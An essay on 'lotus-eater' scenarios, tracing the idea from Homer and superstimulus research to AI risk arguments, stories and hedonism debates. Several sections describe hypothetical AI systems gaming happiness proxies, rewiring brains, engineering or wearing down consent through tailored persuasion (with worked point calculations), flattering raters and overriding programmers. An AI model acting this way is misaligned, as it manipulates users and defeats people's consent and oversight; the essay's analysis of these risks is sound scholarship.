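# Lotus-eater scenarios: how a kindly AI could bypass human consent with engineered pleasure

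## What a lotus-eater scenario is

In a lotus-eater scenario, something pleasant keeps people so content that they stop pursuing their earlier aims, or stop having them. Applied to artificial intelligence, the phrase describes a possible failure in which a system that means well, or seems to, gives people engineered pleasure, irresistible company or a virtual world to live in, and their own choice no longer counts. Writers disagree about whether this could happen, whether it would be bad if it did, and when, if ever, an AI may overrule people for their own good.

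The name comes from an episode in book 9 of Homer's *Odyssey* (Murray's 1919 translation). Winds blow Odysseus's ships off course for nine days before he reaches the country of the Lotus-eaters. He sends three men inland to find out who lives there. The Lotus-eaters mean them no harm and give them some of their fruit to taste. Whoever eats it no longer wants to report back or go home, only to stay and keep eating. Odysseus drags the men weeping to the ships, ties them up beneath the rowing benches, and orders the rest of the crew aboard before anyone else can try the fruit.

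The drug and the rescue both override the men's wishes. The lotus took away their wish to go home, and Odysseus then acted against their new wish to stay. In another translation of Homer's *Odyssey*, he leads them back "sore against their will". Homer explains why Odysseus hurried the rest of the crew away (they might eat the lotus and forget home too) but not why he took back the men who had already eaten it. He may have done it for their sake, or because he needed rowers. It is also not obvious that he left them better off. They next meet the Cyclopes, one of whom eats several of the crew, and Odysseus is the only man of the company to reach home.

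### Superstimuli

The lotus is fictional, but biologists have found real superstimuli, which are artificial stimuli that trigger an evolved response more strongly than the natural things they imitate. The idea grew out of work by the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who showed animals dummies and varied their features to see which ones the animals responded to. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an innate response always depends on only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. A male stickleback guarding its territory attacks a crude model fish with a red belly far more fiercely than a lifelike model without one. A robin attacks a tuft of red feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown.

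Tinbergen and a colleague got similar results when they offered herring gulls model eggs of different shapes and colours. Shape mattered, though gulls would try to incubate many rounded objects that were not eggs, across a very wide range of sizes. Blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well, but red ones did not, because gulls throw red things out of the nest. When a gull found a red wooden egg of normal shape and size, it would start to sit down, stop, peck hard at the egg, and start to sit again. It was responding separately to roundness and redness, and the two responses conflicted.

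Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends ran the gull experiments with oversized eggs. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made others that were square, glass or gigantic, and in the 1950s and 1960s swapped them for real ones in a colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls cared little about colour or spots. They left flat eggs lying beside the nest and showed little interest in square ones. But if an egg was big and its corners were round, a gull would do everything it could to get it back into the nest. Baerends and his colleague R. H. Drent continued the experiments for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté*, credits them with a stricter method than Tinbergen's, because they gave the birds pairs of models to choose between, which made it possible to identify the cue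 a bird was using. Wild gulls rarely encounter giant eggs, so there was little selection pressure for an upper limit on the response.

Some of this research has not held up well. Beer (2020) recounts in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* that critics attacked Tinbergen's model of instinct and that he largely gave way. Biologists often cite another of his experiments as proof that gull chicks prefer to peck at a red patch on the parent's beak. According to *Tinbergen revisited*, however, the original data showed more pecks at a black patch, and Tinbergen blamed a flaw in his method and later adjusted the figures. Exaggerated signals also don't always get a stronger response. For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo nestlings to barn swallows and expected the parents to bring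 more food. The parents did not, and the males brought less. Superstimuli exist for some cues in some species, so a claim that a particular human product is one needs its own evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, applied the idea to consumer goods in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). He calls a candy bar a superstimulus because it contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could find. Those tastes were once a fairly reliable sign of healthy food. Manufacturers can now supply the taste without the health, and competition improves only the taste because customers can't taste whether food is healthy. He expects the same of video games. If a company can take half of a rival's customers by making its game 5% more addictive (the numbers are his illustration), it has a reason to do so, even after players start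 to lose their jobs. No one in this account wants to harm the customer. He closes with Simon Funk's online novel *After Life*, in which biological humanity is, in Funk's words, "simply marketed out of existence" because artificial children are cuter, sweeter and more fun to raise than real ones.

Others now apply the idea to AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. Watson (2025), a machine intelligence engineer, predicts that by 2035 companions will fit each person's psychological needs so closely that human relationships, which take compromise and effort, will seem needlessly hard. She also expects virtual offspring that provide the rewards of caring for a child without the difficulties. Her greatest worry is that people will lose their drive, since an AI could supply the feeling of success without the achievement. Watson thinks careful development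 could still avoid this. Her essay is an expert's forecast and contains no measurements, so it describes how the idea might apply to companions but doesn't establish that it does.

### Consent and well-being

Bypassing consent does not require force. Consent is permission given by someone who is competent, adequately informed and not coerced or manipulated. Odysseus's men ate the lotus-eaters' fruit willingly, but nothing in Homer suggests that anyone told them what it would do. By this definition, they consented to eating the fruit but not to forgetting their homes.

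Autonomy means directing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Consent concerns a particular act, while autonomy concerns how a whole life goes, and a person can lose autonomy without anyone forbidding them anything. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Someone who hides a drunk friend's car keys so that the friend won't get hurt is acting paternalistically, and so was Odysseus, if he acted for his men's sake. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's capacity to reason and choose. A salesman who explains why a product is worth buying is persuading, but if he notices that the customer is lonely and prolongs the chat until leaving without buying would feel rude, he is manipulating.

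Whether the lotus harmed the men is a separate matter, and it depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually group the answers into three theories:

- Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well for a person exactly to the degree that its experiences are pleasant. If the fruit keeps working, the men who eat it are doing very well.
- Desire theory is the theory that a life goes well to the degree that what the person wants comes about. The lotus makes trouble for it, because the men wanted to go home before they ate and wanted to stay afterwards, and the theory needs some rule for deciding which of these desires counts.
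- Objective-list theory is the theory that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. A man who has forgotten his family has lost something, even if he never misses them.

The best-known attempt to decide between these theories is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. The theories do not settle the question of consent by themselves. A hedonist can object to drugging people, perhaps because those who do it are likely to misjudge what will please them. Someone who thinks the lotus ruins a life may still think adults have a right to eat it.

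### Four routes around consent

An AI system, a person or a company can get around consent in several ways. The examples below are small and familiar, and none requires AI.

The bluntest method is *imposing the pleasure* without asking the person. A host pours vodka into the party punch and tells no one. The guests may well have a better evening, and some might have agreed if asked, but the host made the decision for them. An AI that put a mood-lifting drug into a town's water supply would do the same on a larger scale.

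*Engineering a yes* means asking in a way that almost guarantees agreement. For example, many websites ask visitors to accept tracking with one large, bright button and hide the option to refuse behind two or three menus. When a visitor clicks the button, the company records that they gave permission, but the click is poor evidence of what they would have chosen between two equally prominent buttons.

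With *wearing down refusal*, the person may know exactly what is on offer and may already have said no, but the offer stays within reach until they give in. Supermarkets put sweets beside the checkout, where shoppers have to wait on every visit. Yudkowsky uses superstimuli to explain why this works. Resisting any temptation takes effort, he argues, and human self-control evolved against weaker temptations than the ones now on sale. He treats willpower as a supply that runs out with use, which is a disputed theory in psychology. Readers of his post objected that people can plan ahead. One pointed out that anyone who finds candy too tempting can avoid places that sell it, and added that in economists' models such measures keep proving good enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. Another had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he strongly suspected he would become addicted.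 Planning ahead is a fair answer for people who see the danger coming and can stay away from it, but it helps less when the temptation is on a phone they need for work.

The last route is *changing the person* so that they approve afterwards. This is preference change, which alters what someone wants rather than what they get. The lotus worked this way, and so do piano lessons. Parents make a reluctant child practise, and twenty years later the grown child is grateful. The gratitude is sincere, but the lessons helped to create the taste behind it, so it cannot show by itself that the parents were right. A child trained to love something worthless might be just as grateful. Most people accept this kind of shaping from parents, partly because a small child cannot yet consent and someone has to decide. They would be less willing to accept a stranger doing it to an adult.

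In practice the routes overlap. A companion app might attract a new user with a flattering free trial, then send a message whenever the user stays away for an evening. After a year, the user no longer much wants to see friends. The company first engineered the user's agreement, then wore down their refusal, and finally changed the person. The user may truthfully say they are happy with the arrangement, but this is weak evidence that they ever consented to it.

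### Neighbouring cases

A lotus-eater scenario differs from deception for gain because the person receives the promised pleasure in full and may still want to stay after learning how it works. A swindler who fakes love online to get someone's savings delivers nothing he promised, and the victim wants out on learning the truth. The motive usually differs too, since the swindler knows he is not doing the victim a favour. The distinction is less clear when a company sells pleasure at a profit. A candy maker wants money, but the customer does enjoy the candy. Commercial products belong in the discussion to the extent that they hold people by pleasure rather than by lies.

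A free and informed choice to pursue pleasure is not a lotus-eater scenario. Suppose a retired woman reads about what an immersive game does to its players, talks it over with her family, tries it for a week with a fixed end date, and then decides to spend most of her days in it. Her family may think it a waste, and an objective-list theorist may agree, but she has consented and nobody bypassed her judgement. Calling her a victim just because the game is very pleasant would make every strong pleasure suspect.

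### What is in dispute

Disagreement about lotus-eater scenarios comes down largely to four questions.

1. Does a good life need more than good experiences? If it doesn't, it is hard to say what the lotus-eaters lost.
2. Can someone consent to a pleasure that changes what they want? The difficulty is sharpest for wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, because the person who agreed beforehand and the person who approves afterwards may not want the same things.
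3. Do AI systems trained to please change their users? This one is a matter of fact, and the answer could differ between a casual user and someone who talks to a companion every night.
4. Can people be protected without overruling them? Odysseus used force, and his men wept. Whether warnings, waiting periods or limits that people set for themselves could do the same work is partly an empirical question and partly one about how much pressure still counts as leaving the choice to them.

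## The case that a well-meaning AI could bypass consent with pleasure

Writers on AI risk have argued for about twenty years that good intentions, and not only malice, could lead to a lotus-eater scenario. Designers would only have to build a system meant to make people happy, define happiness slightly wrongly, and give the system enough power. The argument has four steps.

1. Nobody can write down everything that makes a life go well, so designers give the system a proxy goal, which is a measurable stand-in such as reported happiness, smiles or approval.
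2. While the system can do little, the actions that raise the proxy are mostly the ones that improve people's lives.
3. As the system becomes more capable, it has more ways of raising the proxy, and some of them do nothing for anyone's life.
4. Changing the person is one of those ways, and it may be the cheapest.

Proxies fail in ordinary computing too. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig wanted to lose weight and used a computer to plan his diet. He wanted to feel full, and he measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar a day because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. Dantzig could dismiss the plan because he saw it before anyone acted on it, and drinking the vinegar would not have made him approve of it.

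The best-known example of a plan that changes people's brains comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk. He imagines a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, whose goal is to maximise human happiness. Rewiring people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars might be easier for it than maintaining a utopia that suits the brains they have now. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes this passage in order to attack it.

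Suppose designers score an AI on how happy people say they are, from 0 to 10, and a lonely man says 5. Helping him find friends and work he likes might take two years and raise his score to 7. Putting an implant in his brain's reward system might take an afternoon and raise it to 10. If only the score counts, the AI would choose the implant because it is faster and raises the score more. The man's later answers would not reveal that anything had gone wrong, because he would keep saying 10.

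The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. If the goal is to make us smile, the system paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins. If the goal is to make us happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

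An obvious remedy is to have the system check with its programmers, but this could fail because their approval is also a proxy. In 2011 Yudkowsky thought such checking an extremely good idea, as Loosemore reports, but he also saw that if the goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more completely than any improvement to the code.

Few people dispute that targets diverge from what they are supposed to measure. The argument's more doubtful assumptions are that a system would search widely enough to find brain surgery as an option, and that its designers would let it pursue only the score.

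### When the system has to ask first

Suppose the designers add a rule that the system may not change anyone who hasn't said yes. A certain change earns the system 5 points if the person agrees and nothing if they refuse. When the system asks plainly, 10% of people say yes, so it earns an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points per person. After months of persuasion tailored to the individual, 95% say yes, which raises the average to 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points. Unless the persuasion itself lowers the score by more than 4.25 points per person, a system that maximises points will persuade. It follows the rule every time without having to lie or threaten, and its records will contain an agreement from everyone it changed.

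A yes is normally a sign of consent, but the rule fails because it doesn't check whether anyone manipulated the person into saying it. A better rule would count a yes only from people who would have said yes to the plain question. Persuasion would then be worth 0.5 points, the same as asking, and the system would have no reason to spend months on it. But someone would have to work out what each person would have said, and the system may be the only one able to do so.

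Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that people's consent could be engineered even if nobody set out to persuade them. In his thought experiment, people ask a hostile but tightly restricted AI to design possible futures, which they inspect and then accept or reject. The AI must faithfully carry out whatever they accept, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to offer. It therefore designs what he calls a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering where no inspector will look. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection can cover, so the AI has plenty of room to hide the suffering.

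Armstrong then drops the assumption that the AI is hostile. Siren worlds are among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so a program that searched all possible futures for the one that best passed inspection could find one. It could also pick what he calls a marketing world, which has no hidden evil but scores highest because it is good at winning over inspectors. He remarks that people in a truly good world wouldn't constantly announce how happy they are.

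Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. People could accept the first future that seems good enough, or choose among the outcomes of 25 real yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions give about 33 million possible futures, probably too few to include anything so specialised. One reader objected that a very high score from inspectors is no reason to think a world is worse than a random acceptable one. Up to some point, a stricter standard for seeming good should also produce better worlds. Armstrong's argument does not show where that point lies, so it establishes that the danger is possible but not how large it is.

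### Three stories

Novelists and bloggers have followed these mechanisms further than the papers have. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), polite black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Since people can hurt themselves doing almost anything, the humanoids gradually take over almost everything. When their inventor tries and fails to destroy them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, thinking his old fears were delusions. The main character, Underhill, now knows what happens to unhappy people and hurriedly assures a humanoid that he is very happy. The humanoids begin by *imposing the pleasure*, though mostly as comfort and safety, and finish by *changing the person*. Underhill's answer also shows that reported happiness can fail as a measure for the simpler reason that frightened people lie about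 how they feel.

Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) gives the machine many more rules. Its programmer wished only for people to be happy and added 107 precautions, including that it must never want to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. The AI concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially created partners could. It sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and supplies the partners. Stephen, the main character, wakes up young and healthy beside the most beautiful woman he has ever met, and learns that he has lost his wife and daughter. When he protests, the AI says it fully understands and knows how people would have wanted their programmer to design it, but their objections are not on its list of prohibitions.

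This is a clear case of *imposing the pleasure*. The ban on altering minds also leaves a gap, because the AI can still change people by changing their surroundings. It predicts that people will be considerably happier in about a week, and that Stephen's wife will not stay faithful for the decades he would need to reach her. One precaution does work, which is that the AI shuts down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. This happens before Stephen has left the room, but the AI has already finished its work by then. Some readers found the result rather attractive, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it.

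In Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a piece of *My Little Pony* fan fiction, an AI called CelestAI runs an online game and aims to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It may not upload a person's mind into the game's world, or alter it, without their consent, a rule that Yudkowsky's programmer left out. So it studies and befriends the players, and offers to upload each of them when they are most likely to accept. As people leave, the outside world empties and life gets harder for those who stay. CelestAI is both *engineering a yes* and *wearing down refusal*, using the method of the 4.75-point strategy on the whole human race. The people inside say their lives are wonderful, but readers still argue about whether it is a horror story.

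The authors chose which rules their machines would follow, so the stories can't prove that every set of rules would fail. But they make it plausible that banning one route will push a powerful system towards another.

### The objection that it would know better

Many people first object that a machine clever enough to do all this would know that nobody had meant it to. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, made this objection to Yudkowsky in 2006, in an exchange that Loosemore recounts. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence that learned to recognise human happiness from pictures of smiling faces, then filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because nothing in its training had taught it that those don't count. Hibbard answered that the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

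Loosemore turned this into a general argument against what he calls the Maverick Nanny scenario, in which a machine puts everyone on a dopamine drip because it means well. If a person seriously proposed rewiring everyone's brain to make them happy, he writes, most of us would question that person's sanity. He sees no reason to call the same proposal superintelligent when it comes from a machine.

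Loosemore's main argument is that such a machine would contradict itself. A machine that capable would know that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that changes to its reasoning methods can have unexpected effects and that it often has to cut a search short. Its programmers, moreover, would be telling it that the drip is a mistake. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as certain while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls this hidden assumption of certainty the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He denies that he is mistaking the machine for a human, because the contradiction would exist whatever the machine valued.

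A longer version of the essay, published by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), adds that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored evidence many times before, which makes it hard to see how it became intelligent enough to be dangerous. The essay also proposes that engineers add code to check each plan against what the programmers say they intended, and rank efficiency far below that check. A machine that has to ask before it acts would have to ask people before rewiring them, so Yudkowsky's scenario could never begin.

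Loosemore thinks his opponents wrongly picture a machine that reasons from explicit logical statements and maximises a single number. He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints, so no single badly worded goal could misdirect the whole system. He says that no machine of the logical kind has reached human level, while about seven billion intelligences of the swarm kind exist in the form of people. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because people have often forced things on others for their own good despite loud protests.

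In online discussions of the essay, he distinguished between chosen and forced wireheading. He said that if Buddhist monks ask a machine to help them reach a state like the dopamine drip, that is their decision. He did not think someone who would let people wirehead was insane, and he called the ethical questions about voluntary wireheading serious and unanswered. His argument was only about a machine that forces the drip on people while they scream in protest and then claims that they asked for it.

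A commenter replied that a smart enough machine would not need violence, because it could use "choice engineering" to make the rest of the population want what the monks want. Loosemore called this guesswork and said it assumed the point in dispute. He argued that if the machine asked people beforehand whether they would agree to such persuasion, they would refuse, and the checking code would forbid it. The commenter answered that some of an advanced machine's plans might be too complicated for people to understand what they were being asked. He also suggested that the change could come in stages, with people agreeing to tasty food, then to slightly tastier food, and so on up to wireheading. Loosemore complained that his opponents were treating the machine as all-powerful. In that case, he said, its programmers might as well order it to travel back in time and perfect its own design.

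That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes a machine could talk people into anything, but it does not address the small steps, which need only a series of questions that each sound harmless. Asking permission to persuade is not an obvious solution either. Suppose the system in the earlier example describes its persuasion as regular conversations about the person's options, and 60% of people accept. The strategy is then worth 0.6 × 4.75 = 2.85 points, well above the 0.5 points for a plain question. The checking code protects people only if it can tell whether they understood what they were agreeing to, which is harder than recording their answer.

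### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, who writes on AI safety, had already replied to an earlier statement of the argument. He wrote that a superintelligence might understand its makers' wishes better than they do and still have no motive to fulfil them. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" is in this position. Bostrom makes the same reply in *Superintelligence*.

Bensinger thinks programmers cannot avoid the problem of building a safe AI by telling the system to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them. They have to write that instruction for an early system, when neither they nor it understand human values well, so the system's later wisdom cannot help them write it. They must describe "better values" in terms the early system can follow, and if the description is slightly off, the system will develop towards the wrong thing. If they did manage to make it care about what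 they really meant, they would already have solved the problem of building a safe AI.

Loosemore and Bensinger disagree about what kind of mistake the dopamine drip would be. Loosemore treats it as an error of reasoning, and a machine that allows for its own errors ought to accept correction. Bensinger thinks the reasoning may be sound, because the drip does maximise the quantity the programmers chose. Their mistake was choosing that quantity. A chess program that allows for its own miscalculations might check its moves more carefully, but this would not lead it to question whether it should be trying to win. Loosemore is right that engineers could build a machine that treats its own goal as a possible mistake, but they would have to build it that way, because intelligence alone does not guarantee it.

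Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have changed part of this debate. They are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and take instructions in ordinary language, so nobody has to define happiness in code. A good one can explain why putting people in jars is not what anyone means by making them happy. One sympathetic reader of Loosemore's essay noted that the Maverick Nanny requires a machine with goals hard-coded by programmers, including a full but wrong definition of happiness. An ordinary chatbot doesn't fit that description. Language models also resemble Loosemore's swarm more than his logical machine, since their behaviour comes from a vast number of small numerical connections.

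Bensinger's distinction still applies to them. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is a proxy goal. A model could accurately represent that a user wants honest criticism and still produce flattery, if flattery earned better ratings during training. Researchers have begun to test how often this happens. Understanding also doesn't protect against a bad instruction. If a company tells a model to keep users talking for as long as possible, a model that fully understands the instruction will follow it more effectively.

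### When nothing is misaligned

In that last case the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Companies that sell AI companions could compete the way Yudkowsky described makers of candy and video games competing, and obedient AI systems can speed up their search for whatever keeps customers from leaving. This would bypass consent mostly by *wearing down refusal*.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and around 70% is consumer spending, so the economy largely consists of people producing things for other people. If AI can do nearly all the work,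 that dependence ends. Firms that keep humans in charge then lose to firms that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence politics and culture. People could therefore lose control of their future without any AI seizing power.

In the bleakest version of this economy, thinking is cheap while land, energy and raw materials are scarce. People may struggle to afford necessities but have plenty of engaging virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. In this account, people lose the power they had as workers, voters and customers. The pleasures don't cause that loss, but they would make it easier to bear.

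Pleasure plays a more active part in culture. AI can supply unlimited affection, patience and understanding, which other people rarely can, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI companions taking over as colleagues, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. They say this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that it could weaken an old safeguard. Customs and ideologies that seriously harmed their followers used to die out when their communities failed, but AI systems could keep them going without healthy human followers. AI can also produce and test new material faster than people learn to be wary of it, as they slowly learned to be wary of spam. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues warn of superstimuli far more potent than today's social media.

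The paper describes mechanisms and historical parallels but does not estimate how likely the process is or how fast it would happen. Much depends on whether AI replaces human labour almost everywhere and on how governments respond. In a milder version, people remain rich through investments or a basic income and lose only their relative influence. The argument still raises a problem for consent that the jars do not. Each person may freely agree to have an AI companion without ever being asked whether they want to live in a society where most people have one.

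Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an assistant that does what its user intends can still leave the user with less control. By agency they mean having several worthwhile goals to choose from and being able to achieve them, now and in the future. They borrow part of this definition from Philip Pettit, whose republican tradition objects even to a kind master. An intent-aligned system, as they define it, chooses the action it expects the user to rate most highly, given the user's goal. Because dealing with the system changes the user's goals, it can get high ratings either by serving a complicated person well or by making that person simpler and easier to predict.

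For example, a man asks an AI assistant to plan his evenings. At first he goes to the theatre, sees friends and studies Greek. The assistant suggests more of whatever he rated highest, he enjoys it, and after two years he mostly watches one kind of television series. He may have liked every suggestion and never felt any pressure. Mitelut and colleagues point out that feeling in control is different from being in control, and that people are poor at noticing when they have one without the other. Users will therefore not give the system lower ratings when they lose control.

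To remedy this, they make agency a separate part of what the system maximises. Each available goal gᵢ gets a value f(gᵢ), based on how achievable it is and how much it would add to the person's well-being. The person's total agency is the sum of these values, F = Σ f(gᵢ). Because a plain sum would let a large gain in one goal make up for the complete loss of another, they multiply the new value of any goal whose value has fallen by a penalty factor, ζ. The system maximises the expected rating plus this adjusted sum.

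The formula as written adds no penalty when a goal disappears entirely. Suppose the man's goals are worth 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 9, and a suggestion would raise the first to 10 and wipe out the second. The new total is 10 + 0 + 2 = 12, and the penalty doesn't change it because ζ times zero is zero. With ζ at one half, the formula does penalise a goal that shrinks from 3 to 1, counting it as 0.5. Basing the penalty on the amount lost would fix the problem and keep the idea.

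Mitelut and colleagues also simulated simple learning agents that received truthful recommendations without coercion. Chance biases could grow into a loss of agency. When the AI could influence what the agents valued, it changed their goals drastically, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. Because the agents were so simple, the simulations show only that such a loss is possible. The claim that intent-aligned systems tend to simplify people also seems to hold only if the system benefits from its users' future ratings. If training rewards only the present answer, the system has no incentive to make users easier to please later, although narrow recommendations might still do so by accident.

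The paper acknowledges in a footnote that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer, and better for their well-being, than one that pursued the goals they had chosen. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's defence of agency. The man with his television series might not object, and a hedonist would ask what the man has lost if he enjoys his evenings more than he used to.

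## The case that engineered happiness is good for people

A hedonist would answer that the man has lost nothing, as long as he really enjoys his evenings more. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, gave hedonism its classic form in 1789. He proposed to measure a pleasure by its intensity and duration, by how certain and how near it is, and by whether further pleasures or pains tend to follow it. His list doesn't include the source of the pleasure, so an hour of pleasure from an electrode counts for as much as an equally intense hour with a friend, although the hour with a friend may lead to more pleasure or less pain afterward.

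Few philosophers today are hedonists, and many think Nozick's experience machine refuted hedonism. The theory's remaining defenders have several replies and disagree about whether a person would be better off in the machine.

### Why only experience could benefit anyone

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) relies on the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a person only if it changes what her experiences are like. For readers who don't find this obvious, Bramble gives an argument about posthumous fame. If fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could do so after she died. But Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson both longed for recognition, died without it and then became famous, and their lives seem no less unfortunate for that. Bramble concludes that fame does a person no good if it never affects her experiences.

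Bramble admits that the argument isn't decisive, because posthumous benefits might exist but be very small. The argument also works better against fame than against knowledge. Dead people know nothing, so someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself can explain why it no longer benefits the dead without conceding that only experience counts.

Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, compares three lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and kind, and enjoys it all. Q spends her whole life attached to a machine that replays P's experiences. Hedonism implies that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp expects most people to recoil from that. The third person, R, does everything P does but enjoys none of it. If achievement and virtue were good for people in themselves, R would be doing rather well, which is hard to believe.

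R's case shows that enjoyment may be necessary for a good life, but a hedonist must also show that nothing else makes a life better. Perhaps real achievement benefits people only when they enjoy it. Crisp asks why achievement should add anything alongside enjoyment if it adds nothing alone, but many things work only in combination, as a key does with its lock.

Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) addresses this kind of worry. Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude that people take towards things, such as being pleased that one's children are well. A hedonist can then give extra weight to pleasures taken in things that are true. Feldman's example is a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, although they all despise him. With the adjustment for truth, his pleasures are worth less than those of a man whose family does love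 him. The drawback is that two men with identical experiences can now differ in well-being, which the experience requirement rules out.

### Why people recoil from the machine

Nozick argued that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside, and concluded that there is more to a good life than feeling happy. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, objects that this argument relies on two meanings of the word "matters". Something can matter to us because we want it, or because it makes our lives go better. He imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave them for their own sake, even though smoking them brings no pleasure and does people no good. Neuroscientists have found that wanting can occur without liking in real brains too.

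People might also be judging something other than well-being. A life in the machine helps nobody else, looks unattractive, and leaves human abilities unused. Someone could dislike it for any of these reasons and mistake that dislike for a judgement about what is good for the person inside.

Silverstein's last explanation is habit. Following the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he suggests that we learn to want what has made us happy. A student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it, and after some years she wants to do it even on days when she doesn't enjoy it. In the same way, people repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want contact with reality for its own sake. This habit almost always serves them well, but the machine is an exception because losing touch with reality there doesn't hurt. Silverstein concludes that it is good that we want to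 stay out of the machine, even though our lives would go better for us inside it.

He also claims that this history supports hedonism, since all our desires lead back to happiness. That goes too far. Children often learn to count with sweets, but that doesn't make arithmetic about sweets. Natural selection presumably shaped pleasure as well, so the same reasoning, taken one step further, would imply that only having descendants is good for us. Crisp, who gives a similar explanation of why people came to value achievement, recognises that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but replies that its value seems to depend less on culture and other people's opinions.

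Bramble reviews other explanations, including fear of technology, disgust and a bias towards the status quo, which philosophers have tested in survey experiments. He doesn't think they account for everything, because many people can set such feelings aside and still think the machine would not be best for them. He thinks a hedonist can agree. In his view, the greatest pleasures are those of love and friendship, which the machine may be unable to supply. Someone who doesn't love you will eventually get small things wrong, such as when to be patient and when to tease, and over the years you will miss something even if you never work out what. He says that if a machine could get all of this right, plugging in would be best.

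Bramble's theory supports the dopamine drip much less than it supports the experience machine. He holds that a pleasure that brings nothing new adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, though he allows that a familiar pleasure can still be useful, as when a morning coffee gets someone ready for the day. The implant that kept the lonely man answering 10 would therefore do him very little good after the first few days if each day felt the same, while the slower plan of friends and work would keep adding to his life. A hedonist AI that accepted this view would have no reason to put people in jars. But many people will find the view hard to believe, because it implies that a thousand identical happy mornings are in themselves worth no more than one.

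Crisp accepts a conclusion closer to the lotus-eater scenario. He imagines an angel offering a soul a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which feels like floating very drunk in a warm bath and can last as long as the soul likes. Crisp argues that a hedonist can prefer Haydn's life, because some enjoyments are so much better than others that no amount of the oyster's pleasure could outweigh them. But suppose the angel also offers to alter the soul's desires, so that it will want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. In Crisp's 2003 account, enjoying an experience means wanting it for how it feels, and stronger wanting means more enjoyment. He says the hedonist has to accept that the altered soul would be better off as an oyster. For this kind of hedonist, changing what a person wants is a good way to benefit them.

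### Raising the whole range of mood

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to engineer happiness without making it uniform. His 1995 manifesto called for abolishing suffering in all sentient life, mainly by genetic engineering, and he looked back on it in an interview, Pearce and Joy (2025), *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He starts from the idea that each person has a default mood, or set-point, to which they tend to return after good and bad events. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as saying that no improvement in people's surroundings can raise it permanently. He therefore proposes to raise the set-point directly.

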